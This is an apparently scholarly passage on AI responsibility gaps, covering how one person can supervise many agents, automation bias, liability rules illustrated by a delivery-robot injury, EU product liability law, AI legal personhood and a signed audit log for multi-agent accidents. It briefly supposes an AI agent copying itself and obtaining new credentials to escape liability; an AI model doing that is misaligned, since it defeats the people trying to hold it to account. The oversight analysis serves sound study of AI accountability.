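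This argument rests on incentives, which governments can change. A treaty might remove some of the pressure if each side could check that the others were complying. But checking would be difficult, because a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may look identical from outside. Companies face a milder version of the same problem. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that without AI tools "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools".

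Sparrow also doubts that human approval would be enough even if armies kept it. He describes research on cockpit displays in which a computer interprets radar and other data and presents the results to the pilot as moving icons. Each icon is marked as friend or enemy and shown with its estimated threat. A pilot who fires because an icon is wrong is in the same position as the pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers because a display showed an attacking column.

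Automation bias complicates this. Some pilots will have only the icon to go on, and they have a good excuse if they had reason to trust the display. Others will have heard something on the radio that casts doubt on the icon but will trust it anyway. The case for blaming them is stronger, but the experiments suggest that many careful people would have done the same. An air force that knows this and still gives the pilot three seconds to decide bears much of the blame.

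### Ten agents and one supervisor

Software agents can leave a supervisor with even less time. Suppose one person supervises ten agents, each of which takes 600 actions an hour. Together they take 6,000 actions an hour, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the supervisor has

3,600 ÷ 6,000 = 0.6 seconds per action.

Nobody can read an email in 0.6 seconds, let alone decide whether the agent should send it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in when something goes wrong, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. At this speed, a supervisor cannot approve every action and has to oversee the agent in some other way.

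| What the supervisor does | Workload with ten agents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan for every 100 actions | 60 plans an hour, one minute each | A harmful step that the plan does not mention |
| Checks a random 1% of actions | 60 actions an hour, one minute each | Nearly all rare errors get through |
| Approves only payments and deletions (say 1 action in 200) | 30 actions an hour, two minutes each | Harm from other kinds of action |
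| Sets limits before the work starts | None while the agents work | Harm within the limits |

Random checks are good for finding recurring faults. If 5% of the agents' actions share the same fault, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But random checks are poor at preventing a particular disaster. If one action in 1,000 does serious damage, the agents will take about six such actions an hour, and the supervisor will sample one about every 17 hours, after it has happened.

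Supervisors can approve an agent's plan beforehand, but a plan to "tidy up the customer database" may not specify which records the agent will delete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the results, and that testers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do. It concludes that people have to supervise agents while the agents are working, which has become harder as AI systems have become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

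Setting limits avoids part of this difficulty, because a limit can work even when nobody predicted the error. The pharmacy program, for example, could order only up to a fixed quantity, and an agent could be allowed to delete only files that have a backup. The supervisor controls how bad the harm can be, though not each action, and can fairly be held responsible for choosing those limits.

Often, however, supervisors don't choose how many agents they oversee or which actions they must approve. A manager who assigns ten agents to one supervisor and requires approval of every action is like the employer who gave a recruiter 36 seconds for each rejection. The log will record the supervisor's approval even though the manager left no time to review each action properly.

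### When supervision improves results

Supervision can work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems, including CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents working together did better than agents alone. People can tell an agent what they prefer, supply knowledge it lacks, adapt when the task changes and correct the agent's errors. But they can correct errors only if the system makes it possible to find them.

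It also helps if the supervisors know the work and care about it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them judge matters in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Workers there want to finish quickly, so they had little reason to check the AI's advice. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their own work. Where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker.

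This is encouraging, but a short study with experts may make supervision look easier than it is. Experimenters usually include plenty of errors so that there is enough to measure, whereas a supervisor at work may go months without seeing one, and that is when attention fails. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial tasks, and no longer reflects what supervisors do.

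*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out conditions an employer can provide. Supervisors need to know that they may overrule the system, and overruling it must not harm their careers, for example by making them miss a target for cases processed. They need to see the system's confidence and limits at the moment they decide. Their training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

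An employer could keep using such cases after the training ends. Suppose a hospital adds 50 known errors to the program's diagnoses that a doctor reviews over a year, and removes each one before it can affect a patient. If the doctor catches 45, they have real control over the program's mistakes, and it may be fair to blame them for missing an obvious one. If the doctor and equally careful colleagues each catch only 10, the hospital has learned that the job it designed does not give anyone that control. It would then have little excuse for blaming the doctor when a real error gets through.

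## Closing the gap by law or by taking responsibility

If a hospital finds that its doctors cannot catch a program's errors, it could limit what the program does on its own. It could also leave the program as it is and settle in advance who will pay and who will answer for it when something goes wrong. According to premise (6), no arrangement of this kind with fewer drawbacks would work as well as keeping AI tool-like.

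### One injury and four legal rules

Suppose a courier company buys delivery robots that keep learning after the sale. After four months, one of them learns to cut across a cycle path, which saves 40 seconds. It knocks Maria off her bicycle and breaks her hip, and treatment and lost wages cost her €80,000.

Maria might first sue the manufacturer for negligence. She would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm and that this failure caused her injury. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains that courts test foreseeability by asking whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. The manufacturer will say that the robot passed every test and learned the shortcut only in Maria's street. Maria can reply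 that anyone could foresee a collision with a cyclist, but she still has to identify a precaution that the manufacturer neglected. If there was none, she gets no compensation, for the same reason that nobody is to blame.

Vicarious liability helps if an employee made a mistake. In Asaro's example, an employer pays if a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but not if the driver has taken the truck to visit a friend. If the courier company's remote supervisor was watching a film when the robot crossed the path, Maria can claim from the company even if its managers did nothing wrong. If the supervisor was paying attention, the company has no careless employee to answer for. Lawmakers could extend the rule to robots, but they would have to decide what counts as careless behaviour by a robot, perhaps by comparing it with what a careful human courier would do.

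Strict liability can apply even when no one could have foreseen the harm. Someone who keeps a tiger pays for any damage it does, however good the cage was. If the law treated owners of learning robots the same way, Maria would only have to show that the robot knocked her down. Under product liability, she would also have to show that the robot was defective, but not that anyone had been careless.

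| Rule | What Maria has to prove | Does it matter what anyone could have foreseen? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this injured her | Yes | The careless person or company |
| Vicarious liability | An employee was careless at work, and this injured her | Yes, for the employee | The employer |
| Product liability | The robot was defective, and the defect injured her | Only in part | The manufacturer |
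| Strict liability for owners | The robot injured her | No | The courier company |

None of these rules guarantees that whoever is liable can pay the claim, so lawmakers often add compulsory insurance. Suppose the company runs 2,000 robots, which cause five injuries like Maria's in a year. The claims come to €400,000, or €200 per robot. If each robot makes 10,000 deliveries a year, insurance adds about two cents to the cost of each delivery, plus the insurer's costs and profit.

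The courier company chose to use the robots, earns money from them and can spread the cost over its customers, while Maria was just riding her bicycle. These are reasons to make the company pay even for something it could not have prevented, though that may seem unfair. Paying does not imply that the company did anything wrong.

Asaro has more practical doubts. Strict liability may discourage useful products, and it favours large companies because hobbyists and open-source developers could not pay for much damage. Insurers must also be able to estimate the risk, which may require more predictable machines, and some catastrophes may be too large to insure.

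### Europe's revised rules

In the European Union, Maria's claim against the manufacturer would depend partly on when the robot went on sale. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Rules from 1985 still govern older products. The new directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, which give the lawmakers' reasons, this includes AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

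The directive removes two excuses that Matthias allowed. The first is that the product changed after leaving the factory, which his lift manufacturer could say of its lift. Under the directive, courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning when deciding whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that can still update the software cannot escape liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale. The second is that the manual described the machine properly, which Matthias thought was enough for the manufacturer to hand over responsibility. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

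The directive also makes it easier to prove a case involving an opaque machine. If Maria's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court will presume that the robot was defective. The court will also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and Maria shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

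Foresight still matters in one defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. National governments may restrict this defence. As in the Hugging Face case, much then depends on how the court describes what went wrong. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that particular shortcut before the robot reached Maria's street, but any competent engineer could have noticed that the robot was free to try new routes across cycle paths without slowing down, and could have changed this.

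The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination. Matthias's executive could not use it to claim for the missed meeting, and April could not use it to claim for the job she lost because of a biased program.

People with such claims have to rely on other laws, and the European Commission has dropped a proposal that might have helped some of them. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have lightened the burden of proof, let courts request evidence from AI providers and presumed causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that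 in February 2025 the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. The Commission formally withdrew it that October.

The 2025 Florida verdict against Tesla shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Tesla owed only its 33% share of roughly $129 million in compensation. Under the European directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, so on the same findings the plaintiffs could have claimed the full amount from Tesla, leaving it to recover what it could from the driver. But a strict liability award, however large, would not have condemned Tesla's conduct as the punitive damages did.

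Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore thinks that strict liability "solves the wrong problem". If Maria receives €80,000, the law has closed the gap in compensation, but we still don't know whether anyone owes her an apology or deserves her resentment. For many victims, though, the money may be the more urgent problem. Danaher's point that punishment is harder to transfer than compensation still holds, because a person who deserves prison can't pass that on to an insurer.

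### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens think someone can take on the blame itself. They accept Sparrow's argument about programmers and robots, but propose that a president or general sign what they call a "blank check". As a condition of holding the office, this person would accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do, and praise if the weapons do well. Champagne and Tonkens say the army should not use the weapons if nobody will sign.

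Champagne and Tonkens admit that blaming a general who agreed to answer for the weapons resembles scapegoating, because the general may have had no other part in the act. They think consent makes the difference. The general knows that the weapons may do terrible things and, unlike a scapegoat, is free to refuse. They compare this with a patient who accepts the risks of an operation, and with a ship's captain who accepts blame for what the officers do.

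Kiener replies that blame requires fault. If the general took every reasonable precaution, they are not at fault, and agreeing to be blamed does not change that, any more than people become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If the general was careless, we can blame them for that with or without the agreement.

This seems right about blame, though it does not make the agreement worthless. If I offer to pay for anything my friends break at a party, it is fair to send me the bill for a vase but odd to resent me as if I had smashed it. Similarly, a general's consent could make it fair to demand their resignation after Sparrow's aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers, but it could not make the general a murderer.

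Consent can justify heavy burdens only if the person can realistically refuse. A colonel who must sign or leave the army has less choice than Champagne and Tonkens assume, and they accept that someone who signs under coercion is not liable. Kiener adds that the officer has to decide before knowing what the weapons will do, which leaves the officer very little control over harm that may lead to a prison sentence.

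The proposal is more convincing as a way to make officers careful. A general who expects severe punishment if the aircraft massacres people will want to see the test results, and may insist that it fly only where there are no civilians. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign such an agreement. If most refused, that would be good evidence that the people who know the weapons best do not trust them.

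### Answering after the harm

Kiener proposes that people can take responsibility by saying so, even after the harm has happened. A promise creates a new duty, and Kiener thinks a declaration such as "I will answer for this" can do the same. The duty is to explain what happened, and perhaps to apologise, see how the victim is doing and take steps to prevent a repeat. It does not include accepting blame or punishment.

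Suppose Hanna, who designed the robot's route learning, visits Maria in hospital and makes this declaration. If there really was a gap, no particular person owed Maria an explanation before the visit. Now Maria can insist on one from Hanna or excuse her from giving it. Kiener thinks this power matters because it gives Maria a say in what happens next and is a way of acknowledging that she has suffered more than bad luck.

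Kiener argues that Maria's need for an explanation does not by itself give Hanna a duty to provide one, because wanting someone to have a duty does not create it. My neighbour is not obliged to paint my house, however much I want them to be. Even if a victim's needs do sometimes create a duty to help, Hanna's declaration settles what she owes and to whom. That would be useful even if Kiener is right to argue elsewhere that AI often leaves too many people answerable, because Maria would know whom to ask.

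The objection that blame without control is unfair is much weaker here, because Hanna is volunteering an explanation and nobody is entitled to punish her. But if taking responsibility is voluntary, it may never happen. Kiener thinks it can be wrong to stay silent when the harm is severe and nobody else could answer meaningfully, and that employers could make answering for a system part of certain jobs. Kiener would let only people involved in making or using the system take responsibility for it, which rules out a spokesperson with no connection to the robot. Employers would still have to choose carefully, because a company could pick a junior engineer who knows little and made none of the decisions.

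Goetze thinks people like Hanna have reason to take responsibility because of their connection with the system. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is all right and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

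Goetze argues that the parents are "morally entangled" with what the child does. Their choices helped form the child, so it is unclear where their agency ends and the child's begins. Developers are in a similar position even when a system learns for itself, because they choose the training data, define what the system is rewarded for and decide when training has succeeded. Hanna may therefore have to apologise, explain, help arrange compensation and change the robot, though she is not to blame for the crash. Goetze also thinks developers can take some credit when their systems do good, as proud parents do.

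If someone objects that Hanna did not control the robot, Goetze can agree and point out that the parents did not control the child's arm either. We ask both to put things right, whether or not they deserve resentment. This is a good answer as long as we ask for something modest, but it would not justify dismissing Hanna or making her pay €80,000 herself.

Goetze is less convincing on how strong these duties are. On Goetze's account, the duty is stronger the more central the connection is to a person's identity, so parents usually owe more when their child behaves badly than citizens do when their country does. An engineer who lives for robotics would then owe Maria more than an equally involved colleague who only works for the salary. It seems better to ask how much each engineer contributed and can explain, which is closer to Kiener's view.

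Law can make these moral remedies easier. A company facing a negligence claim may tell Hanna to say nothing, for fear that an apology will look like an admission of fault. If the company has to pay regardless of fault, it has less to lose by letting her talk to Maria.

### Making the system itself answer

An owner may also be dead, anonymous or hidden behind several companies. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They propose that the law could treat such a system as a person for the limited purpose of suing it, without settling whether it is conscious.

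Leibo and colleagues use maritime law as their model. A shipowner may be abroad or impossible to identify, so courts can "arrest" the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage, even though nobody thinks the ship did wrong. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A company can own property but cannot vote, and an AI system could likewise be sued without having any of the rights that protect human beings. A court could seize its money or stop it from running.

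One proposal for AI systems that have owners is a fund like the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave owner set aside for a slave to do business with. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could operate.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant object that legal personhood for machines would shield the people behind them. The *peculium* shows how this could happen, because it limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. If the courier company gave each robot a fund of €20,000 and the law limited the company's liability to that amount, Maria would be €60,000 short. The company would keep the profits and shift most of the risk onto her. The company could also let a robot's fund run out, retire the robot and register another.

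Leibo and colleagues recognize part of this danger. A program can copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest business closes and reopens under another name, so they want permanent identifiers and a record of which agent created which. These measures mostly keep the agent from escaping liability. The owner could still escape it unless the law also let Maria claim the missing €60,000 from the company. If she could, the robot's personhood would add little except where no owner can be found.

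Asaro doubts that treating AI systems as legal persons would solve the problem, partly because it is unclear whether the person would be one copy of a program or all of them. Seizing an agent's money also doesn't make the agent culpable. Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, would say that the agent is accountable only within a useful fiction that its developers set up. This fiction may be harmless if the same rules make clear which real people have to pay and explain. It would be bad for Maria if the developers could use it to avoid doing either.

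### Tracing a harm to a person

All these remedies work better if people can find out what happened and who was involved. Leibo and colleagues describe a system in which an agent needs a registration certificate to do business, and the registrar checks the operator's identity. The companies that supply the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered agents. With such a system, Scott Shambaugh could probably have learned at once who was running MJ Rathbun.

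When many agents have contributed to a harm, a name is not enough to work out who is responsible. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a record in which every message between agents or their human supervisors carries the sender's digital signature. The sender must list the earlier messages it is acting on and state the new message's intended effect. The system regularly seals the record so that altering or deleting a message later leaves evidence.

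After an accident, Audita discards commands that never took effect and asks which of the others made a difference. For each remaining command, it looks for the smallest set of commands, *X*, without which the accident would not have happened. Sometimes this is true only if certain other facts, *W*, stay as they were. The degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (size of *X* + size of *W*).

Suppose a planning program and a traffic program each told the robot to cross the cycle path, and either command would have been enough. Removing one would not have stopped the robot, so *X* contains both and each gets a degree of 1/2. If the robot would have crossed only with both commands, removing either one would have saved Maria, and each gets a degree of 1. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, so this method avoids the assumption of fixed shares that weakens Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem.

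Audita finds a sender at fault only if the sender has a high degree and also broke a duty that somebody registered beforehand, such as a duty to stop the robot when a cyclist approaches. A supervisor can therefore be at fault for failing to send a required stop command. A program that only passed on someone else's instruction correctly is involved but not at fault.

Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language-model agents that solved school mathematics problems, some with deliberate faults. Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, where zero is perfect, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the logs and named a culprit. They also simulated 300 robot accidents in which nobody was at fault. Audita assigned no blame, while the language models blamed someone every time, even though they could answer "none", which is a reason for caution about using chatbots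 to investigate accidents. Audita's scores are less surprising, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of causation and duty that Audita applies.

When Du and Chen changed the registered duties but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases. If the robot's manufacturer writes the list and leaves out any duty to check for cyclists, everyone will appear in the record to have followed the rules. Regulators or courts would need to be able to find the list itself negligent. Audita also misses any influence outside the recorded messages and cannot detect a stolen signing key. Du and Chen intend its results to inform courts and insurers, not to replace their judgement.

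Better records close gaps in evidence. They can show that an apparent responsibility gap was ordinary negligence, as when the log shows that the supervisor ignored three warnings about the cycle path. They can also give Hanna something accurate to tell Maria. But if everyone took proper care, a perfect record will only confirm that they did. And if it traces the crash to a program that broke a registered duty, premise (3) still rules out blaming the program, so someone has to ask who built it and who let it control a robot.

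### How much is left for tools to do

With these remedies, Maria could get compensation, an explanation from someone who understands the robot, and a reliable account of the crash, while the robots go on learning. But there might still be no person who deserves blame. Tool-like robots would not guarantee one either, since a robot could still hit her on a route that a careful employee had approved.

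For injuries like Maria's, premise (6) therefore looks false. Insurance and strict liability cost a few cents per delivery, while restricting every robot to human-approved routes could cost much more. The premise is more plausible where these remedies would fail. No fund can compensate the soldiers whom Sparrow's aircraft kills, and an insurer cannot cover a catastrophe larger than its reserves. Victims of an agent that runs on unregistered software may have no one to sue if nobody can find the person running it. In such cases it makes more sense to restrict in advance what the system can do.

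Elsewhere the requirement still applies in a weaker form, because whoever has to pay or answer for a system has a reason to make it more tool-like. Suppose keeping the courier robots to approved routes would reduce the number of broken hips they cause from five a year to two, and the cost of claims from €200 to €80 per robot a year. If learning new routes earns the company less than €120 per robot a year, it will save money by switching the learning off. If learning earns €500, the company will keep it and pay for the three extra injuries, unless a safety regulator decides that cyclists should not have to bear that risk.
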